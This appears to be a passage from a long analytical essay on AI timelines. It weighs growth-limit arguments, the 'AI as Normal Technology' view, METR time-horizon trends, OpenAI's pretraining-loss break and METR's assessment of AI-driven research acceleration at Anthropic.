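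The weak point is that Karnofsky uses "wild" in two senses. The radical and conservative views are wild because they put us at an unusual moment, whereas the sceptical view is wild only if the sceptic is overconfident. Someone who is 95% sure that we will never settle the galaxy need not believe in a strange coincidence, because it may be too hard to keep a settlement alive around another star. Karnofsky can reply that this still leaves a 1 in 20 chance that we are among the first members of a galactic civilisation, which is far from what common sense expects.

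The radical and conservative views look the same on a chart of the galaxy's history, but the dispute about AI is entirely about the difference between them. If galactic settlement is equally likely to begin in any of the next thousand centuries, the chance that it begins in this one is 1 in 1,000. The argument therefore can't show that transformative AI is likely by 2100. It can only rebut the objection that nobody could be living at so special a time, since most of the alternatives also make our time special.

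An early period isn't necessarily decisive either. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Karnofsky's essay points out that a message takes about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy. Settlers so far apart would probably split into many competing civilisations, so their future would depend less on how the expansion began.

### How long can 2% growth last?

The belief that the economy will go on growing at its present rate is easier to test, because it makes an exact prediction for every future year. Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On*, works out what happens if the world economy grows by 2% a year, and so doubles about every 35 years, for another 8,200 years:

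1.02^8,200 ≈ 3 × 10⁷⁰

He then estimates the number of atoms in the galaxy by dividing a high estimate of its mass, 4.5 trillion times the mass of the sun, by the mass of a hydrogen atom, the lightest there is. This gives about 5 × 10⁶⁹. After 8,200 years, each atom would have to support about six economies the size of today's. This calculation overstates the room for growth, since people who cannot travel faster than light could not reach most of those atoms in that time.

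The conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact figures. If the true limit were a million times higher, an economy growing at 2% a year would reach it only about 700 years later. At 1% a year, the economy would take about 16,000 years to reach the original limit, which is still a small fraction of the time humans have existed.

Many readers objected that an economy can grow without using more matter. A better song needs no more atoms than a worse one. Karnofsky replied in *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"* by trying to imagine how valuable life would have to become. Suppose that the best second of your life was worth as much as everything the world now produces in a year, and that somebody could live a whole year of such seconds. Now suppose that every atom in the galaxy was a person having that year. Growth of 2% would take us past even this within about 9,150 years. (He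 puts ten times too many seconds in a year, but the correction brings the date forward by little more than a century.)

Karnofsky concedes that this is not a proof, since people might learn to create value on that scale. But he thinks that anyone who understood so well how to turn matter into value would rearrange everything quickly and then reach a limit, rather than improve things by a steady 2% a year for thousands of years. This seems right, and if it were wrong, the future would be far stranger than anything in the forecasts of AI.

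A more serious complaint is that the result is nearly trivial, because anything that grows by a fixed percentage will eventually pass any fixed limit. The calculation shows that steady percentage growth can't continue forever, but very few people who expect things to go on as normal have ever claimed that it would; they are thinking of their own and their children's lifetimes.

It also does little to show when growth will end. If today's growth is equally likely to end in any of the next 82 centuries, the chance that it ends in this one is about 1%. Energy limits could come much sooner. On his blog Do the Math, the physicist Tom Murphy calculates that if energy use grows by 2.3% a year, it will take about 275 years to exceed what solar panels covering all the land on Earth could supply. In Scientific American's *Growth Has an Expiration Date*, he adds that waste heat would boil the oceans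 in a little over 400 years whatever the source of the energy, and concludes that growth in energy use must end within a century or two.

Murphy expects growth to stop. The economist Robin Hanson had earlier calculated, much as Karnofsky did, that an economy doubling every 15 years would grow by a factor of 10²⁰⁰ in ten thousand years. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* uses Hanson's result to support a forecast of growth rates near zero. People who expect explosive growth and people who expect stagnation therefore both use this kind of calculation.

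A quiet future that breaks no limit is easy to describe. If growth starts at 2% a year and the rate halves every century, the economy will never exceed about 18 times its current size. Davidson's preferred explanation of steady growth, in which the economy slows as the population stops growing, leads to roughly this kind of future.

Karnofsky lists stagnation and collapse as possibilities alongside explosion, and says he has not yet brought in any detailed reasoning about AI. An explosion would be short, because an economy that doubled every year would reach the same limits within about 250 years. He doubts that stagnation is the most likely outcome because growth has sped up throughout history, so his case depends on how far we can trust a curve fitted to rough estimates covering thousands of years.

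The sum's one use in judging forecasts of AI is to show that growth of a few per cent a year must end one day. Such growth has lasted for only a couple of centuries out of thousands of years of civilisation. These are reasons not to treat it, as some people do, as the natural state of an economy, which only an extraordinary cause could change. Anyone who expects it to last for the next fifty years should be able to give a reason that applies to those years.

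### A sceptical alternative for the coming decades

Narayanan and Kapoor give such a reason in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They describe four stages between a discovery and its effects: researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people decide to use them, and organisations, laws and habits change to suit. Each stage has its own speed limit, so they expect AI to transform the economy over decades.

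*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) points out that even if AI finds promising drugs very quickly, clinical trials still take years. Better AI would not automatically shorten them, though regulators could perhaps allow faster kinds of trial. Similarly, air traffic controllers still use technology from the mid-twentieth century, although the harm from not replacing it is obvious.

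Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish a product's release from its use. ChatGPT gained 100 million users in two months, but about a year later it had only 200 million. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), they report that almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users chose them on any given day. In surveys by the American Medical Association, the share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

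Their other main claim is that superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people at almost everything, is incoherent as people usually conceive it. They argue that human ability depends on our tools, including AI, as well as our brains. They also argue that machines could not outperform people at most real tasks by as much as they do at chess, because people are less limited at those tasks. As tests of their view, they predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

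They add that much of what limits AI's power lies outside the AI system, so it could not escape those limits by improving its own design. They also think that people can keep control of AI without first solving alignment, the problem of giving AI aims that match ours, and that doing so does not seem particularly hard.

This alternative is much better than "things will go on as normal", because it names a mechanism. It is also less ordinary than its title suggests. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, compares AI with the Industrial Revolution and expects the jobs of the future to be radically different, so people who think AI will change very little cannot cite him in support. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, complains that Narayanan has described a fairly near future in which company bosses could leave most of their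 big decisions to AI.

### Is there a middle ground?

Narayanan and Kapoor warn that a compromise between their *AI as Normal Technology* and the scenario *AI 2027* may contradict itself. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* explains why. In *AI 2027*, a company develops superintelligence largely inside its own laboratory and then releases it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, researchers depend on what they learn from real use, so they cannot get far ahead of everyone else. Someone who picks a date halfway between the two forecasts has not said which account of progress is true. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore say that if they are wrong, they will probably be wrong "wholesale".

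Yet Kapoor and Narayanan allow for one kind of middle position. In their guide, they say that their arguments about the economy and about safety hardly overlap, so a person can coherently accept one set without the other. The journalist Derek Thompson, for example, agrees that AI will change the labour market slowly but fears that it will help people carry out cyberattacks and make biological weapons. In their reply to him in May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan grant that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption", but they trust in better defences.

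It is also coherent to believe that AI will soon take over most AI research while hospitals, courts and building firms still change slowly. AI companies can use a new tool the day they build it, without having to persuade a regulator or train many customers. So evidence against one of the two accounts does not automatically support the other. Both could be wrong, and a good part of the probability may lie with views that nobody has yet written down in as much detail.

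### How the alternative has fared so far

Narayanan and Kapoor say they want to make predictions that can test whether AI is behaving like a normal technology. They make this harder by giving no probabilities and by offering their view partly as a recommendation, which events cannot refute. The clearest counterevidence they have named is recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates the research that produces better AI. They accept in a footnote to the guide that they are more likely to be wrong if someone achieves it.

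The economy has behaved as Kapoor and Narayanan expected. They quote Thompson's summary from May 2026: American growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that seemed easy to automate. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, the historian of technology Lee Vinsel (2026) even calls people's adoption of AI boring. But an ordinary economy in 2026 is weak evidence against explosive growth in the 2030s. If Kapoor and Narayanan would have given it a 95% chance, and a believer in later explosive growth 80%, the Bayes factor in Kapoor and Narayanan's favour is only about 1.2.

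AI's uneven progress on easily checked and open-ended tasks is better evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's account, which predicts such a gap. AI has improved very fast at tasks whose results are easy to check, but when Kapoor and colleagues had AI agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers without hesitation. People who expect AI to replace the best human researchers in 2027 have to expect this gap to close within about a year. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test regularly with newer models.

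Narayanan and Kapoor's view of self-improvement has become harder to defend. In September 2025 they wrote that the AI community was nowhere close to achieving it, and that their account would hold even if AI began to improve itself. In July 2026 Narayanan said that the account holds "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. By November, Kapoor and colleagues described measuring progress towards self-improvement as one of the main tasks of their new research organisation. METR's estimate that AI had sped up research at Anthropic also fits badly with "nowhere close", though it does not show that AI can improve itself without people.

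There is nothing wrong with changing one's mind in this way, and Narayanan still argues that no laboratory achievement will suddenly put everybody out of work. But Narayanan and Kapoor's account now holds only until there is a discontinuity, so it cannot also be evidence that a discontinuity is unlikely. They need separate evidence for that, such as the rejected papers.

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting may soon be tested. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, AI forecasters are close to the accuracy of the best people and improving rapidly. If AI forecasters level off at about the human level, Narayanan and Kapoor will have been right that people are already near the limit of what anyone can predict, but if they keep improving, the prediction will fail. Both sides should first agree on which tools the human team may use. Narayanan and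 Kapoor allow simple automated tools, but they also count AI among the tools that extend human ability, and a team that may consult the best AI forecaster can hardly lose to it by much.

Nobody has yet tested the claims about AI far more capable than today's, including that people could easily keep control of it and that adoption would still be slow. In *AI is not a normal technology*, the blogger theahura (2026) argues that comparisons with earlier machines fail because AI is fully general. Factory machines created new jobs that only people could do, but if AI can do everything better than people, it can also do any new job it creates.

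This argument assumes that AI will come to do everything better, which Narayanan and Kapoor dispute. Even if it does, we can't infer from the argument when the change will happen, because firms may take decades to hand over work that a machine could already do. But theahura has found the weakest point in the comparison with electricity. Electricity could not redesign factories or retrain workers, so factory owners had to wait for people to do it. AI that could manage a reorganisation would remove some of the delay, though clinical trials and building permits would still take time. A company that ran on such AI from the start would have no old habits to change, and nobody has yet seen how quickly such companies could take business from the rest.

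## How much can a trend prove?

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the economy slowly because earlier technologies did. People who expect AI to soon take over research point to how quickly it has improved on tests. Both groups are extending a trend. Trends are a useful check on intuition because other people can examine them, but the same data can usually be extended into several very different futures.

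### When a trend should beat intuition

In January 2020 there were few cases of COVID-19, and few people could imagine closed schools and overflowing hospitals. Karnofsky points out in *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?* that the only alarming thing at first was how fast cases were growing. In an invented example, 100 cases that double every three days become about a million after 40 days. The trend can't last, since after 80 days there would be more patients than people, but it can easily last long enough to fill the hospitals. Intuition misleads people here because they judge by the number of cases they can see, which stays small until shortly before it becomes very large.

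Karnofsky also compares forecasting AI to heating water. Water doesn't bubble at 70°F or 150°F, but anyone who knows that it boils at 212°F can predict that it will boil if the temperature keeps rising. That forecast depends on knowing the boiling point, as well as seeing the temperature rise. We know the boiling point only because people have boiled water before, but nobody has seen AI become transformative, so we can't know its threshold in the same way.

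Karnofsky distrusts attempts to plot how impressive AI is. Computers beat the best chess players in 1997, long before they could reliably tell dogs from cats, so AI does not master tasks in the order of difficulty people would expect. He has often seen one AI researcher call a result huge while another called it minor. He prefers to look for underlying quantities that change in a regular way, such as the size and cost of AI models, and then argue about what will happen when they reach a certain level.

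### Three curves that start alike

A quantity grows *exponentially* if it increases by the same percentage in every period, so that it doubles at regular intervals. In *hyperbolic* growth, which Bostrom assumes in his model of an intelligence explosion, each doubling takes less time than the one before. *S-shaped* growth looks exponential at first and then slows as it approaches a ceiling, as when a rumour spreads quickly until most people have heard it.

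The table shows one invented curve of each kind. The S-shaped curve has a ceiling of 1,000, and the hyperbolic one becomes infinite in year 20.

| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic | S-shaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 8.0 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| 4 | 16.0 | 16.2 | 15.8 |
| 7 | 128 | 216 | 114 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 5,701 | 506 |
| 15 | 32,768 | about 32 million | 970 |

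For the first four years the curves stay within about 7% of one another, which is too close to tell them apart with measurements that might be off by 10%. By year 10 the hyperbolic curve is eleven times as high as the S-shaped one.

Growth nearly always levels off in the end, but the early part of an S-shaped curve contains almost no information about the height of its ceiling. A sceptic therefore needs some other reason to think that the ceiling is near.

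### The day the population was to become infinite

The forecast of an infinite population that Thorstad cites comes from Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, who published it in the journal *Science* in 1960 under the title "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". They fitted a hyperbola to population estimates covering about two thousand years:

*N* = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99

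Here *N* is the number of people and *t* is the year. On 13 November 2026 the bottom of the fraction reaches zero and the population becomes infinite. The formula also implies that the growth rate in any year is 0.99 divided by the number of years left until that date.

| Year | Population by the formula | Actual population | Growth rate by the formula | Actual growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
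| 1975 | 3.6 billion | 4.1 billion | 1.9% | about 1.8% |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.1 billion | 3.7% | about 1.3% |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | 7.8 billion | 14% | about 1% |

When the day came, about 8.3 billion people were alive.

For three decades the forecast looked too low, if anything. In 1990 the world had 5.3 billion people, and the formula predicted only 5.0 billion. Anyone who checked only the totals would have seen no problem until the mid-1990s. The growth rate showed the problem much earlier. The formula required it to keep rising, but it peaked at slightly over 2% in the 1960s and then fell. By 1985 the formula required growth of 2.4%, and the actual figure was about 1.8%.

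The trend broke because people began to have fewer children. Women had about five children each in the early 1960s and have fewer than half as many now. More children survived, more girls went to school, families moved to cities, and contraception became easier to get. Von Foerster and his colleagues had explained the trend by arguing that larger populations cooperate better and so overcome the natural limits on their numbers. That may explain how a growing population could feed itself, but not why parents would keep wanting large families.

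It was already clear in 1960 that the formula had to fail before 2026, because an infinite population is impossible. Demographers had also described how birth rates fall after death rates do, and French families had been getting smaller since about 1800. A United Nations projection from 1958 put the population in 2000 at about 6.3 billion, much closer to the actual figure than the hyperbola was. But the timing was hard to foresee. Many demographers of the 1930s had expected Western populations to stagnate, and the baby boom proved them wrong. A careful reader in 1960 could have been confident that the acceleration would end, without knowing whether it would end at 5 billion people or 15 billion.

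### The same shape for the world economy

In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), a report for Open Philanthropy, the economist David Roodman fitted a similar curve to world economic output since 10,000 BC. Unlike a plain hyperbola, his model allows for random good and bad luck, so it produces a range of possible futures. It projects an explosion, in which output becomes infinite, between about 2043 and 2065.

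Roodman takes the model's prediction of infinite output as a sign that the model leaves something out, such as natural resources, and as a hint that the world economy may be less stable than its recent steadiness suggests.

A simpler calculation shows why the predicted dates are unreliable. On the simplest hyperbola, the growth rate is 1 divided by the number of years left, so growth of 3% a year means the explosion is 33 years away. Counting from 2026, that is 2059, well within Roodman's range. But growth first passed 3% shortly after 1900, and the same calculation would then have put the explosion in the 1930s. If growth stays at 3%, the predicted date moves one year later every year. Roodman's model is more sophisticated, but it has the same trouble with recent decades, when growth has been slower than the curve requires.

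The two hyperbolas also share a weakness, because both depend on the old feedback loop between people and ideas, which falling birth rates broke. The long record is therefore decent evidence that growth accelerates while such a loop is running. It is weaker evidence than it looks, because historians have to guess most of the figures before 1800 from rough population counts and an assumed income close to subsistence. Forecasting whether AI will restart the loop, let alone in which decade, requires evidence about AI that the historical record can't provide.

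### METR's time horizons

The most cited AI trend is METR's *time horizon*. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by the time a human expert needs, at which an AI system succeeds with a given reliability, usually 50%. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It then has each AI system attempt every task six times and fits a curve that relates the system's success rate to the human time. The horizon is the human time at which this curve crosses 50%.

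The two hours in a "two-hour horizon" are how long the tasks take a person, and the system usually finishes several times faster. Having a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a system can do half of everything people do in two hours. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

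From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon doubled about every seven months. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the test from 170 tasks to 228. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and the estimate since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. The AI systems were much the same, so most of this change came from the choice of tasks, as METR itself says.

The trend's growth rate has nevertheless held up better than the horizon estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human times, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in those times as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which uses a different set of tasks, finds a doubling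 time of 4.8 months. It gives Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 38 hours, whereas METR's estimate was about 12 hours.

Measurements are least reliable for the newest systems, which is where forecasters have to start their projections. When METR enlarged its test, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, notes that the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 has a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Since May 2026, METR has warned that its figures above 16 hours are unreliable.

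Equal distances on METR's chart may not be equally hard to cover, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking them 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This easy stretch alone does not explain the fast recent trend. The best systems crossed it between 2023 and early 2025, and METR's estimates then rose from 60 minutes for an AI system released in February 2025 to 320 minutes for one released in November 2025, doubling about every four months.

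### What a small change in the doubling time does

The AI Futures Project, the group that wrote *AI 2027*, has used METR's trend to forecast the arrival of an "Automated Coder", AI that an AI company would rather keep than its human programmers. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his from 5.5 to 4.5. They gave three reasons: METR's new set of tasks showed a faster trend, the newest AI systems had kept up the fast pace seen since 2024, and they had analysed the older data further.

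A hundredfold rise in the horizon, from 5 hours to 500 (about three months of full-time work), takes log₂ 100, or about 6.6, doublings. That would take about 37 months with a doubling time of 5.5 months, 30 with 4.5 months, and 27 with 4 months. The revision brought the same point nearly a year closer. The revision was partly due to a change in METR's tasks, which is not evidence of whether AI had sped up.

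Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need at 80% reliability, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much. The shorter target takes about 1.6 fewer doublings to reach, which saves more than six months at his new pace. This judgment is hard for anyone else to check, yet it had more than half as much effect as the revision of the measured trend. Together with some smaller changes, the two revisions moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028.

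### Does the line bend upwards?

METR's data up to March 2025 fitted an exponential much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. METR did not fit an S-shaped curve because it saw no sign of a slowdown, and without one, tiny differences in the early data would have greatly changed the estimated ceiling.

There is a decent theoretical argument that growth in AI's horizon must eventually be faster than exponential. People can work on projects of almost any length, and someone who can manage a six-month project probably needs few new skills to manage a year-long one. If AI acquires those skills, its horizon should rise sharply and stop being a meaningful limit, whereas exponential growth would always keep it finite.

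Even a slight bend in the trend can greatly change the forecast. Suppose that the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The horizon would then become infinite after 4 / (1 − 0.9), or 40, months. If every doubling takes four months, the horizon after 40 months is about a thousand times as long as at the start. If each takes 10% longer than the last, it is only about 150 times as long. These three trends would be hard to tell apart after three doublings, which take 10.8, 12 and 13.2 months respectively, because the differences are small compared with confidence intervals as wide as METR's.

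*AI 2027* used a curve that bends upwards, and GPT-5, an early test of that curve, was disappointing. A commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) pointed out that GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, while the curve reached four hours by the end of that year. Progress has accelerated since then, but this could have an ordinary cause. Epoch AI, a research group, found that progress sped up when companies introduced "reasoning" models, which they trained heavily by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards successful attempts. One of the group's four measures showed no acceleration. That measure gives AI only five attempts and no outside tools, and companies have not been training their systems for those conditions.

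nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, makes a sharper observation. The speed of progress at OpenAI roughly doubled once, in 2024, and the speed at Anthropic roughly doubled once, in late 2025. The second speed-up may simply be the first one reaching another company later. If so, it weakens the explanation that Anthropic's AI is now speeding up its own development, which METR's assessment of the company favoured. A step up to a faster exponential and a curve that keeps bending upwards look identical until the next bend either comes or fails to come.

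### What a long horizon would mean

Even if the trend continued until AI had a horizon of one year, it would still be unclear how the world had changed. METR's tasks are self-contained, come with clear instructions, and have results that a computer can score. METR compares its human experts to new hires or freelancers, who know much less about a project than the people who run it. It found that AI did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of running an automatic test. METR expects horizons for different kinds of economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

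Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tries to measure the gap with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. He extends METR's measure to get an 80% horizon of about 27 hours for the best AI of September 2026. That is 133 times the roughly 12 minutes he estimates from OpenAI's internal work.

A factor of 133 is about seven doublings. If horizons on real work also double every four months, they are 28 months behind the benchmark, and the forecasts only need later dates. Naam argues that real-work horizons are also growing much more slowly, which would undermine the forecasts far more. His evidence covers only June to October 2026, and he acknowledges some objections, including that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies. Still, it is the right kind of evidence, and a few more years of it would be more informative than a longer benchmark.

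In November 2026 METR added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported the update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but METR's staff did not find a single AI-designed evaluation useful. Designing good evaluations is a normal part of AI research, and no one can sensibly say how many hours long AI's time horizon would have to be before it could do this well.

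The AI Futures Project has come to a similar view. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write that it is unclear whether any finite horizon would amount to an Automated Coder. They now prefer to extrapolate *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. Kokotajlo put uplift at 2 and expected its excess over 1 to double every five months. He expected an Automated Coder to have an uplift of 20. On those assumptions, the excess must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026.

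This method has a clearer end point, but its starting point is uncertain. A METR study found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. The average answer in a survey at Anthropic was 4. Starting from 1.04 would lengthen the forecast from 21 months to 44, and starting from 4 would shorten it to 13. Lifland and colleagues were encouraged that time horizons, uplift and the companies' revenue all led to similar dates. This agreement is some evidence for those dates, but the same three people chose the inputs for all three methods.

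### The sudden fall in OpenAI's loss

In November 2026 OpenAI published a different sort of record, the *loss* of 13 models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of its own computer code that it kept out of training. Companies first train a language model to predict text, in a stage called *pretraining*, and the loss measures how badly it predicts. If the model gives a probability *p* to the piece of text that comes next, its loss on that piece is −ln *p*, and the overall loss is the average over the test text.

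Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a post for METR, fitted two straight lines to these data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. At those rates, the loss fell more in the nine months after the break than in the three years before it. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR now puts the speed-up at between fourfold and tenfold, depending on how one fits the trend.

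One explanation is that AI has begun to speed up AI research. gw (2026) offers a more mundane one in *gw's Shortform*. On this account, OpenAI had failed for two years to make larger pretraining runs work. When it solved the problem in early 2026, it could apply two years of ordinary human research at once, along with computing power it had not yet used. The loss would then fall quickly for a while before returning to roughly its old pace. gw considers this the leading explanation and says METR should have discussed it.

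The flat part of the record fits this story. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. The Anthropic data published on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) fit it too. Techkoll reports METR's view that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but that the change is less clear, perhaps partly because Anthropic's loss had never levelled off as OpenAI's did. So catching up probably explains a good part of OpenAI's break, but perhaps not all of it. There is also some chance that the break is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but he notes that Toby Ord suspects it and that OpenAI admits its test text is small.

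Even a real break in the loss may not mean a break in what AI can do, because the loss does not measure the effects of reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov finds that among models anyone can download, capabilities at a fixed loss still rise about half as fast as the capabilities of the best such models. METR found no break in two broad indices of capability when OpenAI's loss began to fall sharply. It tentatively suggests that AI systems also differ in how well they use a long stretch of reasoning, which can raise test scores without changing the loss.

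The loss data are therefore good evidence that pretraining at OpenAI improved much faster in 2026 than before, but much weaker evidence that AI progress as a whole has accelerated. The next few models will be more informative than any further analysis of the existing 13.

### Tests for any trend

These cases suggest checking, among other things, how long a trend's record is compared with the projection. Doublings are a better unit for this than years. Von Foerster and his colleagues had two thousand years of population data and projected only 66 years ahead. But the population had doubled only about four times in those two thousand years, and their projection required infinitely many doublings in the next 66.

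Laplace's rule of succession, which Davidson adapted for AGI, turns this into a rough prior. If a quantity has doubled on schedule *n* times and we know nothing else, the chance that it will do so another *m* times is

(*n* + 1) / (*n* + *m* + 1).

In 1960 this rule would have given a 5 in 6 chance that the population would double once more on schedule, and it doubled about three years late. The rule gives no chance that doublings continue forever. METR's horizon doubled about 12 times between 2019 and early 2026, and another seven doublings would take it from 12 hours to about nine months of full-time work. The rule gives that a 13/20 chance, or 65%. If only the eight or so faster doublings since 2024 count, the chance of another seven at that pace is 9/16, or 56%. Neither figure is close to certainty, but someone who dismisses the projection as absurd would need a good argument for lowering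 the chance to 1%.

A known mechanism can justify more or less confidence than the rule. We trust the forecast about heated water because we know why the temperature rises and what happens at 212°F. The mechanism also has to cover the part that could fail, which the theory about cooperation didn't do. For AI, people understand fairly well why more computation and training improve results on tasks a computer can score. They understand much less about why, or whether, this should produce the judgment needed to choose a research project.

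A steady trend can also hide rapid growth in the inputs that sustain it. Chip companies, for example, needed ever more researchers to keep doubling the capacity of their chips. Money is an input to AI, and Kokotajlo and colleagues noted in April 2026 that Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year and was then in the range of $10 billion. Four more years of that growth would bring it to $100 trillion, nearly the size of today's world economy, so the growth must slow before about 2030. If a forecast depends on this growth, the predicted outcome has to come before the slowdown, or the forecaster has to explain what will replace the money.

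It also matters who chose the measure, and when. There are hundreds of AI benchmarks, and people tend to share the chart with the most striking line. METR published its measure in March 2025, so results since then have been a fair test of the trend, apart from the change of tasks. OpenAI chose its own test text and published its loss data after the break had happened. The data may still be correct, but a pattern noticed afterwards deserves less trust than one predicted in advance.

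Finally, the measure must track what the forecast is about, and AI trends are weakest on this point. Von Foerster's formula at least described population, which was what he wanted to forecast. Time horizons measure hours on well-defined tasks, and loss measures errors in predicting text, while the forecasts are about who will do the world's research. Anyone who forecasts from these trends has to link them to research, for example with data from inside companies on how much of it AI completes without help. If that link is only a guess, the forecast can be no more certain than the guess, even if the trend is very regular.

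## How should evidence be weighed when it is itself unusual?

The best data on how much AI contributes to research are inside AI companies, where outsiders seldom see them. In November 2026, an outside team that had seen some of the data reported a speed-up that a group of forecasters had thought very unlikely, but it published very little of the evidence. Later that month, a mathematician released a proof too long for anyone to read. Some people dismiss evidence like this because it is irregular, and others believe it because it is impressive.

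Bayes factors can handle unusual evidence if we count how it reached us as part of the evidence. We then compare the probability that it would reach us in this form if the claim were true with the probability if the claim were false.

Suppose 90% of customers praise a good restaurant and 30% praise a poor one. If three reviews picked at random are all favourable, they have a Bayes factor of (90/30)³, or 27, in favour of the restaurant being good. But if the owner picked the three reviews to put in the window, their Bayes factor is close to 1, because the owner of a poor restaurant with a hundred reviews could easily have found three good ones too. The selection makes the reviews almost worthless as evidence, even though the customers were sincere and the owner copied their words correctly. A false claim can also gain support through a mistake or a motive to mislead, so we need to allow for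 error, selection and motive together.

### METR's look inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic now makes progress about twice as fast as it used to. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment for eleven weeks. METR interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that METR did not ask to try Anthropic's unreleased models and that Anthropic could refuse individual requests.

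The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines results from many benchmarks. METR compared AECI's growth since October 2025 with its growth from March 2024 to October 2025.

| What METR estimated | Result |
|---|---|
| Growth of AECI compared with the earlier rate | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
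| The same with models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgment, including evidence that readers cannot see | about 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would be no surprise |
| Share of the current acceleration due to AI | perhaps 80% |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR tried other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate fell as low as 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration. Brinsa reports that most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The public numbers alone are therefore fairly weak evidence for a doubling.

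METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Anthropic may also have had an unusually slow period before late 2025, which would make the later rise look steeper. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, did not cause the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part at first, and its team was not unanimous about the doubling.

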